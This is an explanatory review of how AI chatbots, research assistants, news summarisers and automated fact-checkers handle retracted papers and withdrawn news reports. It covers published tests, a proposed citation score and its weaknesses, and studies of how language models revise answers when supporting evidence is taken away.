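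On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly called almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. This suggests that the chatbots were judging partly by the author's reputation. The very low false-alarm rate in Thelwall's test therefore doesn't apply to a list full of papers by a discredited author, which is where people would want to run this kind of check.

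Metze's team repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later. This time, some answers described papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It could still help if it pointed users to the papers that journals had retracted, but the article doesn't report whether it did.

### When tools search for sources

Some tests used tools known to retrieve documents before answering. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test in which four research tools answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

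Consensus then began using retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers, down from 18. The comparison was small and had no control group, and other parts of the product may also have changed. Still, it is good evidence that much of the problem was missing data, which a company can fix without training a new language model.

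Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. When Gracia looked up 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, OpenAlex had marked 392 of them. A tool that checked only OpenAlex, which is free, would therefore catch most older retractions. Recent retractions are harder to catch because both OpenAlex and the tool's copy of it lag behind.

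In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay, a librarian, looked more closely at where the tools go wrong by comparing two retracted papers from 2020. One was a study of mentorship among scientists, and its retraction caused much discussion. A journal quietly retracted the other in June 2021, and almost the only public comment was a short post on Retraction Watch.

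Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the famous paper but summarised the obscure one without any warning. According to Tay, it had picked up the famous paper's retraction from later papers that discussed it. Undermind, another research tool, missed that retraction but caught the obscure paper's, because its records had "RETRACTED" in only that paper's title. Whether each tool caught a retraction depended on which documents and titles were in its database.

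The Deep Research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini caught both retractions. These agents search the open web before writing a report, so they could find the Retraction Watch post, which a database of academic papers would not contain. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but the result makes sense because an obscure retraction may be easy to find on the web even if later research never mentions it.

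Some tools seem to avoid the problem by hiding retracted papers. Scopus AI left the famous paper out of its results. Tay had great difficulty getting SciSpace and Scite's assistant to retrieve the obscure paper, and suspects that some tools rank retracted papers very low. Hiding them protects a reader who is looking for evidence on a topic, but doesn't help one who has already read the paper and needs to learn that it was retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that research tools should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, while general chatbots should usually keep them and say they were retracted.

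Tay uploaded a PDF with a large "RETRACTED" stamp to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both summarised the paper without warning that it had been retracted. According to Tay, chatbots often don't mention the stamp unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted. This suggests that they can read the stamp but don't treat it as something to include in a summary.

The models in all these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, especially if they search more readily. The only recent evidence is one example from *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 15 October 2026). McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.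 It is unclear whether ChatGPT searched the web for this answer.

This one example shows that a notice more than nine years old can still fail to reach the user, but not how often the current ChatGPT makes this mistake. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the latest models, or of research agents on a large set of retracted papers.

### Scoring the use of retracted papers

A common score would make it easier to compare new systems. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes one for AI systems that carry out scientific research:

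Rₐ = 1 − U / max(1, S)

Here S is the number of citations that support a claim, and U is the number of retracted papers that the system cites as support without a warning. Citations that discuss a retraction or mention the paper as history do not count towards U. The "max" prevents division by zero when there are no supporting citations.

Suppose a system writes a review of a drug with 20 supporting citations. Three are to retracted papers, and the review doesn't say so. The score is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. If the system had warned readers about two of the three, the score would be 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

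The score treats every supporting citation as equally important. A review scores 0.85 even if the three retracted papers are the only trials showing that the drug works, which leaves its main conclusion unsupported. It gets the same score if nine sound trials also show that the drug works, in which case the conclusion may well survive. Chauhan counts only citations that support a claim, to discourage padding, but a system could still raise the score from 0.85 to 0.95 by adding 40 sound citations for minor claims, without removing the retracted papers.

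An answer with no citations gets a perfect score of 1, because U is zero. GPT-4o-mini's answers about the forged cheetah would score 1 if they cited nothing. A review that deleted its three retracted citations but kept the claims that rested on them would also score 1. So would a system that put a retraction warning on every paper, because the formula doesn't penalize false alarms.

The stem-cell study shows how misleading this could be. Yao and colleagues did not use the score, but it can be roughly calculated from their counts if we assume that each of the 93 answers contained one supporting citation and that invented references count as citations.

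| Chatbot | Retracted papers used | Warnings | Answers with invented references | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 0.99 |

DeepSeek comes out far ahead because the score counts its invented references as papers that haven't been retracted. Only three of its references were real, and one of those had been retracted. Without the invented references, its score would fall to about 0.67, roughly level with ChatGPT's. Anyone using the score would first need to check that the references exist and support the claims.

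The score also depends on which questions are asked. Chauhan estimates that a system drawing broadly on the research literature would often score about 0.998 without doing anything about retractions, because retracted papers are rare, so even a perfect system could score only 0.002 higher. Chauhan therefore recommends looking at the score on disputed topics and those with a history of fraud, where retracted papers are more likely to come up. For those questions, publishing the number of retracted papers used, the number flagged and the number of false alarms alongside the score would be more informative than the score alone.

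Human authors would also score very well on an ordinary sample. About 98% of the biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi examined would score a perfect 1, judged by the retractions known at the study's cut-off. But of the examined papers that journals later retracted, 84% would also score 1, because they had cited no retracted work.

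## News summaries and automated fact-checks after the reporting changes

News summarisers and automated fact-checkers read an article or look up evidence before they answer, so they can pick up even a recent retraction if they read the current version of the page.

### Where a changed source can enter

A news summariser fetches an article, puts its text into a language model's context with an instruction to shorten it, and shows the reader the result. It may also save the summary, which takes less computation than generating a new one for every reader.

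An automated fact-checker turns a claim into a search query, fetches evidence, and uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or leaves it undecided. It may also save the verdict and reuse it without another search when a similar claim turns up.

Either system may therefore use a new copy of the source, an old copy, or only its own earlier output. In the factory example, suppose newspaper A has replaced its report with a retraction notice.

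| What the system uses | What it finds there | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh fetch of A's page | The retraction notice | The model must connect the notice to the claim |
| A cached copy of A's page | The original report | The system must replace the copy |
| A stored summary | "The owner had been warned" | Someone must trace the summary to A and rewrite it |
| A stored verdict | "Supported" | Someone must trace the verdict to A and check the claim again |

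*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services by changing web pages and then asking follow-up questions. In about 60% of the follow-ups, OpenAI's service answered from the old version of a page despite having fetched the new one for the same question. Anthropic's service never did this, and xAI's did so 2% of the time in a test where a page had recovered from an error.

OpenAI's outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) than its updated ones, as if the model had never received the new page. The tool may answer from a stored copy and use the fetch only to refresh that copy for the next question. If so, a publisher could see the fetch in its server logs and wrongly conclude that readers were getting the corrected text.

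In the error test, OpenAI's service kept reporting the original error for about 25 minutes after the fix, without contacting the site. NPR's false report of Justice Alito's retirement was online for only six minutes. A copy saved in that time could have remained in use after the story was taken down, although the delay may differ for a busy news site.

### Faithful summaries of withdrawn articles

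Researchers usually judge a news summary by comparing it with the article. In the largest recent study of this kind, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had three browsers each summarise 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets, for a total of 41,331 summaries. A language model split the summaries into sentences and marked each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it.

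| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

The team examined 90 summaries more closely and found very little outright invention. Most of the problems were loose wording or information that wasn't in the article. Those summaries averaged almost ten sentences, so a contradiction rate of 2.5% means about one contradicted sentence in every four summaries.

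That is a good result for the question the team asked, but it is weak evidence about retractions. Suppose a browser summarises A's factory report in four sentences, all of which match the article. The summary scores 100%, and it would still score 100% after the retraction if the scorer compared it with the saved article. If the browser added a fifth sentence warning that A had withdrawn the report, that would be the most useful sentence in the summary, but the score would fall to 80% because the saved article doesn't support it.

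A better test would compare the summary with everything known on the day someone reads it. Xia and colleagues didn't set out to do that, and their "unverifiable" category probably mixes helpful background with mistakes.

Browser summarisers have the advantage of working on the page the reader has open, so the model should receive any retraction notice the publisher has put there. This won't help when the notice is on a separate page, as the Star Tribune's was on MSN. The model may also leave the notice out, as the two chatbots did when Tay gave them a PDF stamped "RETRACTED".

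### Updating a summary as the story develops

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamSum, a dataset for studying summaries that matched the reporting when written but later went out of date. Each example is an invented timeline based on a real news story, in which later updates overturn something reported earlier. For instance, a summary of battery fires in Australia gives three deaths, and a later update raises the number to eight. The dataset has 3,000 timelines, with 500 reserved for testing. Most of the test cases involve a revised number (206) or a reversed outcome (235).

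The team wanted to correct only the outdated parts of a summary. Their method has three steps:

1. A detector reads the updated reports and gives each word or word fragment in the old summary a score for how likely it is to need changing.
2. The system blanks out the highest-scoring ones.
3. A second model fills in the blanks using the updated reports, and the rest of the summary stays as it was.

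They compared this with leaving the summary alone, with an older method that critiques the summary and then revises it, and with writing a new summary from scratch. The main measure was AlignScore, an automatic estimate of how well a source text supports a summary, with a best score of 1.

| Method | Support from the updated reports | Amount of text changed | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
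| Old summary left alone | 0.54 | 0% | 0 |
| Repair in one pass | 0.63 | 36% | 0.3 |
| Repair in repeated passes | 0.69 | 31% | 7.7 |
| Critique and revision | 0.72 | 27% | 9.5 |
| New summary from scratch | 0.86 | 87% | 7.7 |

Writing new summaries from scratch worked clearly better than repairing the old ones, and it took no longer than the more careful version of the repair. The fast repair could reach an AlignScore of 0.78 by producing many candidates and keeping the best, but it used AlignScore to choose the best candidate as well as to measure success. One of the researchers read the summaries of ten timelines without knowing which method had produced them. The old summaries contained 3.7 outdated claims on average, the repaired ones 1.7 and the new ones none.

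Local repair did better on a second dataset, of everyday conversations, where most of the early summaries were still right at the end. Writing a new summary lowered the support score from 0.85 to 0.83, while repairing only the riskiest quarter of the summaries raised it to 0.88 and repairing all of them raised it only to 0.86. Systems therefore need some idea of whether anything important has changed before they edit. Small edits also make it easier for an editor to see what changed.

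In StreamSum, later reports overturn earlier ones with new information, such as a new death toll, but a retraction often withdraws a claim without replacing it. Filling in blanks works well for changing a death toll from "three" to "eight" but is an awkward way to remove a claim, such as that a factory owner had been warned.

Writing a new summary handles this case more naturally, but only if somebody first removes both the withdrawn report and agency B's rewrite from the input. If B's text stays in, the model will repeat the warning in the new summary, and AlignScore will rate that sentence as well supported.

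### Outdated answers in audits of news assistants

Audits of chatbots are closer to what readers see, but most count outdated answers together with other mistakes. The best-known is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

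The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, including missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim, were the most common, at 31%. Accuracy problems, which included outdated facts, misread sources and altered quotations, affected 20%. The share of outdated answers must therefore be lower than 20%, although the report describes outdated information as one of the most common issues.

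Answers go out of date in different ways. Copilot's retrieval failed when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. Copilot also failed to draw the obvious conclusion from a new fact when it told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants also combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

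Only the first of these problems would go away if assistants always fetched the latest page. The others could also happen with a retraction. For example, an assistant could mention A's notice and then repeat the warning two sentences later.

The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, so the assistants could have found a settled figure. But the early counts were still online, and each had been reasonable when it was published.

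Some of these assistants had improved. The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. There seems to have been no further round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in its coverage of an EBU event.

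Newer chatbots are much better at finding fresh news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. Scores fell by 16 to 17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options.

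More than 70% of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or none at all. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. This suggests that chatbots can pick up corrections that a publisher makes on the original page. But a chatbot that finds a surviving copy of a retracted story will probably extract the withdrawn claims just as reliably.

The team also added small falsehoods to questions about real events. Accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the weakest chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. People who have read a retracted story will often ask questions like these. For example, someone who saw NPR's report but missed the retraction would ask why Alito was retiring.

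NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar test with false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, wrote two questions about each of 15 stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots and the main search engines.

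The chatbots correctly rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They also left it completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though a page of results needed only one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood to pass. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google's summaries rejected the false story most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

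These stories were false from the start, so the test measured resistance to propaganda, not whether chatbots revise an answer when its source changes. It was probably also easier than a test with retracted news would be, because NewsGuard had published fact-checks that a chatbot can find, whereas a retraction may leave only a short notice and several uncorrected copies. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fairly describes the web just after a retraction.

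In one of the failures, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had circulated a video imitating the magazine. A note that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A retraction notice in the same position would be easy to miss.

After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. That protects people who type those exact questions, but it doesn't show whether Bing would handle new questions any better.

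When a claim has lost its only support, the best answer may be that nobody knows, but chatbots have become less likely to give that answer. NewsGuard found that they declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard concluded they had become more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. The NPR test suggests that they have since improved, although it used different questions.

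Other 2026 results look much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections had a factual error. The gap is probably due in large part to the questions, since Suzgun and colleagues asked for a single detail from a recent article, while Forum AI counted any error in a full answer about a contested subject.

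### How a verdict depends on its evidence

An automated fact-checker judges a claim against a particular set of evidence, so its verdict may have to change if the evidence changes. Early systems were not very good at revising their verdicts, because they could often guess the expected answer from the wording of the claim.

In 2021, Tal Schuster, Adam Fisch and Regina Barzilay published VitaminC, a dataset designed to keep models from doing well by guessing from the claim alone. They collected more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that had changed a fact, and paired claims with passages that were almost identical except for that fact. For example, the claim that more than ten people died in a fire might be paired with a passage reporting 12 deaths, which supports it, and one reporting nine, which doesn't. A model that ignores the passages gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. Training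 on these pairs improved accuracy by 10% on fact-checking tests designed to fool models.

FRUIT, a 2022 dataset by Robert Logan and colleagues, built on the idea with a task in which models update Wikipedia text using new evidence. AlignScore, the measure that Zou and colleagues used, was trained partly on VitaminC.

VitaminC typically pairs two versions of a passage, one replacing the other, whereas a retraction removes a passage without replacing it. In the factory example, the verdict on the warning should change from "supported" to "undecided", while the verdict on the death toll should stay "supported". A model could be very good at spotting changed facts and still get the warning wrong by treating the retraction as a denial.

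A reasonably designed fact-checking system can miss changes in the reporting, as a recent example shows. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that checks news summaries against several kinds of evidence. The system extracts up to ten claims from a summary. For each claim, it collects the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results. Two models from different companies then rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 (full support) to 1 (full contradiction). If the average rating is above 0.5, the system rewrites the claim with as few changes as possible.

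Suppose this system checks the claim that the factory owner had been warned. If its copy of A's article predates the retraction, the article supports the claim, and so does B's rewrite if the web search finds it. Ratings of 0.1 and 0.2 would average 0.15, and the claim would stay. If both articles had been removed and the search found nothing, the system would assign a score of exactly 0.5, and the claim would still stay because the score isn't above 0.5. Since the score measures contradiction, a claim can stay even after losing all its support.

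Two smaller design choices could also hide a correction. The system uses only the first 2,000 characters of an article, so it would miss a note at the bottom of a long one. It also saves search results under the query, the type of source and the number of results, but not the date. A repeated query can therefore return evidence from before the retraction unless somebody clears the saved results.

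The gains were small even for ordinary errors. On 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a planted error, the average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. Among the 57 it rose from 67 to 69, so the system must have left most of the errors in place. It correctly left the other 43 summaries unchanged. When Xie and Ni replaced the model that extracts and rewrites claims, the system made no edits, and their other automatic measures moved by no more than two points.

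Xie and Ni emphasise a 22-point lead over an earlier correction method, but they took that method's score of 60 from *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) instead of rerunning the method. Uncorrected summaries scored 81 in their own test, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

Three people also rated 50 summaries before and after correction. Average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, a surprisingly large gain for a system that changes so few summaries. If only five of the 50 accounted for the gain, each would have had to go from nearly the worst rating to nearly the best. Some of the difference may be noise from people rating identical texts twice.

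*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* found that short search snippets were often more relevant evidence than passages from full articles, which could add noise. For retractions, however, a snippet could be worse, because it may show the disputed sentence without the editor's note above it. Gracia explains that a correction to an EU law leaves the original publication unchanged and gives the corrected wording separately, so a fact-checker that retrieves only the original will find the error on an official page.

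No published study appears to rerun automated fact-checks after a real news retraction and count how many verdicts change correctly. The closest evidence comes from edited Wikipedia passages, invented timelines and retracted research papers. How often deployed fact-checkers keep relying on withdrawn news reports is therefore unknown.

### When the fact-check itself changes

Other systems also use published fact-checks as evidence, and these can change too. Many fact-checkers label their verdicts with ClaimReview markup from Schema.org. It has fields for the claim, the person who made it, the rating and the full article's URL, so software can read a verdict without interpreting prose. Google stopped displaying these labels in ordinary search results in 2025 but kept a separate search tool for fact-checks.

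ClaimReview can also hold a correction and the date of the last change, so a fact-checker can publish a revised rating in a form that software can read. But a program that copied the old rating will keep it until it reads the page again. The markup also doesn't have to list the evidence behind a rating. If a newspaper retracts a story that a fact-checker relied on, a program usually can't find the affected rating from the markup alone.

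In September 2020, PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. The fact-check's sources included researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus. Their view later became more widely disputed, so in May 2021 PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database while it reviewed the question, and kept the text online with an explanation.

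A system that had stored "false" should then have changed its verdict to "undecided", not "true". If an assistant had read the fact-check and saved only its own sentence, "experts have debunked this claim", it would have had no link back to PolitiFact and so nothing to prompt it to recheck the claim.

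## How models reason when support for an answer is withdrawn

A model that receives a retraction notice and matches it to the right source still has to work out which conclusions the notice affects. In the factory example, it should stop repeating that the owner had been warned but keep the death toll. In experiments, small open models often got this kind of problem wrong, frequently by abandoning a conclusion that was still well supported.

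### What correct revision involves

Correct revision takes two steps: remove the withdrawn items from the evidence, then infer again from what remains. Park and colleagues write the right answers before and after a withdrawal as

y₀ = f(Cl(E₀), q) and y₁ = f(Cl(E₁), q).

Here q is the question, E₀ and E₁ are the evidence before and after some of it is withdrawn, and Cl(E) is everything that follows from E. The function f extracts the answer to q from Cl(E), giving y₀ for E₀ and y₁ for E₁. A case is answer-preserving if y₀ and y₁ are the same, as with the death toll, and answer-changing if they differ, as with the warning, where the answer goes from "yes" to "unknown".

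The formula for y₁ doesn't contain the old answer. Neither repeating that answer nor rejecting it can replace going back to the evidence.

Answering "no" about the warning would treat the retraction as a denial, which is revision and not contraction in the terms of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985). A survey, *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), explains how the two fit together through a rule called the Levi identity:

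K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising a set of beliefs combines contraction, which removes a belief that conflicts with the new one, and simple addition, which adds the new one. For example, to accept that the owner had not been warned, a reader first gives up the belief that there was a warning and then adds the new belief. A bare retraction supplies no new belief, so the reader has nothing to add.

Even contraction removes more than a retraction requires. Contracting by "12 people died" would mean giving up everything that implies it, including the coroner's count. A's retraction withdraws only A's report, so a model that drops the toll has treated the loss of one source as if it required giving up the claim.

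How a system stores claims also matters. Suppose it stores "12 people died and the owner had been warned" as a single sentence. Deleting that sentence to remove the warning also removes the death toll, and if A later reinstates the warning, adding it back won't restore the toll. Logicians say a system has "recovery" if removing a belief and then reinserting it brings back everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, recovery holds in the 1985 theory, which works with all the logical consequences of a set of beliefs, but fails in related models that store only a list of statements, as most software does.

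### A choice between three candidates

Park and colleagues tested ten downloadable models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model first received evidence and answered a question. A second message then withdrew part of the evidence and repeated the question. The original evidence and first answer stayed in the context, as they would in an ordinary chat.

In SimplePriority, the simplest of the four problem sets, the only rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. If B has priority, for example, the correct answer is B regardless of the scores.

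| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First answer | Answer after B loses priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving | 7 | 9 | 5 | B | B |
| Answer-changing | 9 | 7 | 5 | B | A |

At first, B's priority decides the outcome, regardless of the scores. Once the second message withdraws that priority, only the scores count, and B should win in one case and lose in the other.

The team adapted the other sets from existing tests. In bAbI, the model reads that Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, and says where she is. Withdrawing the garden report changes the answer to the kitchen, but withdrawing the kitchen report doesn't change the answer. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. For example, the premises may be that Anne is blue and kind, that blue people are quiet, and that kind people are quiet. Without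 the premise that Anne is blue, it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind.

The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models. "Direct" means the model gave only an answer, and "reasoned" means it wrote a brief explanation first.

| Problem set | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, reasoned | Should change, direct | Should change, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
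| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The SimplePriority result is the easiest to interpret because the models could clearly do the task before support was withdrawn. Scores on the other sets include cases where the first answer was already wrong, so some of the failures on ProofWriter are ordinary logic errors.

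No model scored close to the 46.7% average. Five kept the right answer in fewer than 30% of the SimplePriority cases, and the other five in more than 60%. OLMo-3-7B scored 0.2%. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, scored 97.8%, but only 40.8% on the answer-preserving cases in FOLIO and 28.2% on those in ProofWriter.

Some of the models' explanations show what went wrong. In one SimplePriority case, candidate S had 837 points and X had 774. After S lost priority, two Gemma models chose X as the highest scorer. They stated the rule correctly but left S out of the comparison, as if the message had removed S as a candidate. The same mistake in the factory story would be to discard the death toll because A's report had mentioned it.

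Models also erred in the other direction. In a ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" and then answered "false" when the right answer was "unknown". A news system that made this error would report that the owner had not been warned. Park and colleagues picked these examples from cases that many models failed, so the examples don't show how common each error is.

Some cases where the answer should stay the same don't test whether a model can find the remaining support. In bAbI and FOLIO, the withdrawn item may have been irrelevant from the start, such as a premise about Anna's job in a question about a cat. Changing the answer then is arguably an even simpler mistake than missing the remaining support. The 500 FOLIO test problems also come from only 24 originals, which the team varied by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions, so a few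 odd originals could have a large effect on the FOLIO averages.

### Keeping stale answers and dropping sound ones

A model can go wrong by keeping an answer that has lost its support or by dropping one that is still supported. If the correct answer changes in every test case, the test can't detect needless changes and will reward a model for always changing its answer.

On SimplePriority, a program that crossed out the candidate who lost priority and picked the better of the other two would get every answer-changing case right and every answer-preserving case wrong. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this, with 98.9% accuracy on answer-changing cases and 0.2% on answer-preserving ones.

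On FOLIO and ProofWriter, a program that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 50% overall, because "unknown" is always the right answer in the cases where the answer changes. The ten models, answering directly, averaged 56.1% on FOLIO, slightly above that baseline, and 35.4% on ProofWriter, below it. On FOLIO's answer-changing cases, the models were also more accurate than they had been before the withdrawal. The most likely explanation is that the withdrawal message pushed them towards "unknown" rather than improving their logic.

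Park and colleagues point out that earlier tests left out cases where a premise is removed but the answer should stay the same. In ReviseQA, every removal changed the answer. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) included cases where the answer should stay the same, but made them by adding an irrelevant fact. Whenever it removed a supporting premise, the right answer became "uncertain". The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every revised question and so got all the removal cases right.

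DeltaLogic is more useful as evidence that models keep outdated answers. Dhanda measured how often a model that was right at first kept its answer when it should have changed it. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B did so in 60% of cases, and Phi-4-mini in 20%. Qwen3-1.7B got every problem right when a new premise supported the statement, and every problem wrong when an existing premise was removed. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, split among several types, so each percentage is based on a handful of cases.

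Qwen3-4B can do very well or very badly at revising an answer, depending on the material. In Park and colleagues' study, it got 91.0% of the answer-changing cases right on FOLIO but only 15.4% on ProofWriter. The ProofWriter result is consistent with Dhanda's test, where the model kept its answers in removal cases also built from ProofWriter. Anyone building a news system would need to test the model on news, with both kinds of case.

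### Reasoning, instructions and training

When the models wrote a brief explanation first, they kept sound answers more often on all four problem sets, by 13 to 28 percentage points. They still answered incorrectly in a quarter of the SimplePriority cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Writing an explanation seems mainly to have made Gemma-3-4B less likely to change its answer. Its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 97.5% when the answer should stay the same and fell from 55.8% to 43.2% when it should change.

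Telling models to reconsider helped much less. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models. The best type told them to judge from the remaining evidence, and one version added, "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." When the models answered directly, instructions of this type raised answer-preserving accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on SimplePriority but fell by 0.8 points on FOLIO.

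Another instruction was nearly the same, telling the models to check the surviving evidence and give whichever answer it supported, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The runs without instructions also started from separately generated first answers, so differences this small could come from the wording or from chance.

*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a related test, in which models were told to correct any misinformation in questions they had the knowledge to answer. They corrected it only 48.25% of the time and still followed it 31% of the time. This task was harder in one respect than acting on a retraction, because nobody told the models which statement was wrong.

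Asking a model whether it needs to re-examine the evidence doesn't seem to be a reliable check either. Park and colleagues' models reported less need to do so when the answer should stay the same on three of the four datasets, including FOLIO and ProofWriter, where they did worst on these cases.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a task, worked far better. After fine-tuning on each problem set, the five models' accuracy on new answer-preserving cases from the same set rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points on average. On SimplePriority, Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 99.8%. Accuracy on answer-changing cases also rose on average, so the models hadn't simply learned to repeat their earlier answers.

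Little of the improvement carried over to other problems. Models trained only on SimplePriority gained an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO's answer-preserving cases, 5.8 on bAbI's and 2.0 on ProofWriter's, but Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned patterns specific to each dataset more than a general method for rechecking evidence, so a newsroom would probably have to train its model on retracted news stories to get a similar benefit.

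Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the strongest current models. They solve much harder logic problems and would probably find SimplePriority trivial, and they can reason at much greater length than the brief explanations Park and colleagues asked for. But real retractions are harder in other ways. The test messages stated exactly which items to withdraw, all the evidence fitted in a short prompt, and the model had only a few possible answers. A publisher's notice may not list the affected claims, and the surviving support may be in an article the model hasn't retrieved. It is unknown how well the best models would handle those conditions.

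### When models take back their own answers

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses "retraction" in a different sense, to mean that a model immediately acknowledges an error in its own answer. No source has changed, and nobody has asked the model to check.

Yang and Jia gave three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tasks such as naming a politician born in New York City. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked separately, for example, where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after the wrong answer to see whether it would retract the answer.

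The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Of all the answers they took back, between 77% and 99% were wrong.

To find out why models so rarely take back their answers, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using a model's internal activity. They call its score the model's "belief". This score predicted whether a model would take back an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When they shifted the internal activity towards "incorrect", the models took back their answers more than 70% of the time. Shifting it towards "correct" almost stopped them from doing so. This is good evidence that the signal helps cause this behaviour.

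Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B were tested in both this study and Park and colleagues'. In one, they mostly kept wrong answers when nothing prompted them to reconsider, and in the other, they often abandoned correct answers after a withdrawal message. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whether a small model changes an answer depends heavily on whether something in the context prompts it to. An agent that had already put the warning in a draft would be unlikely to remove it unprompted.

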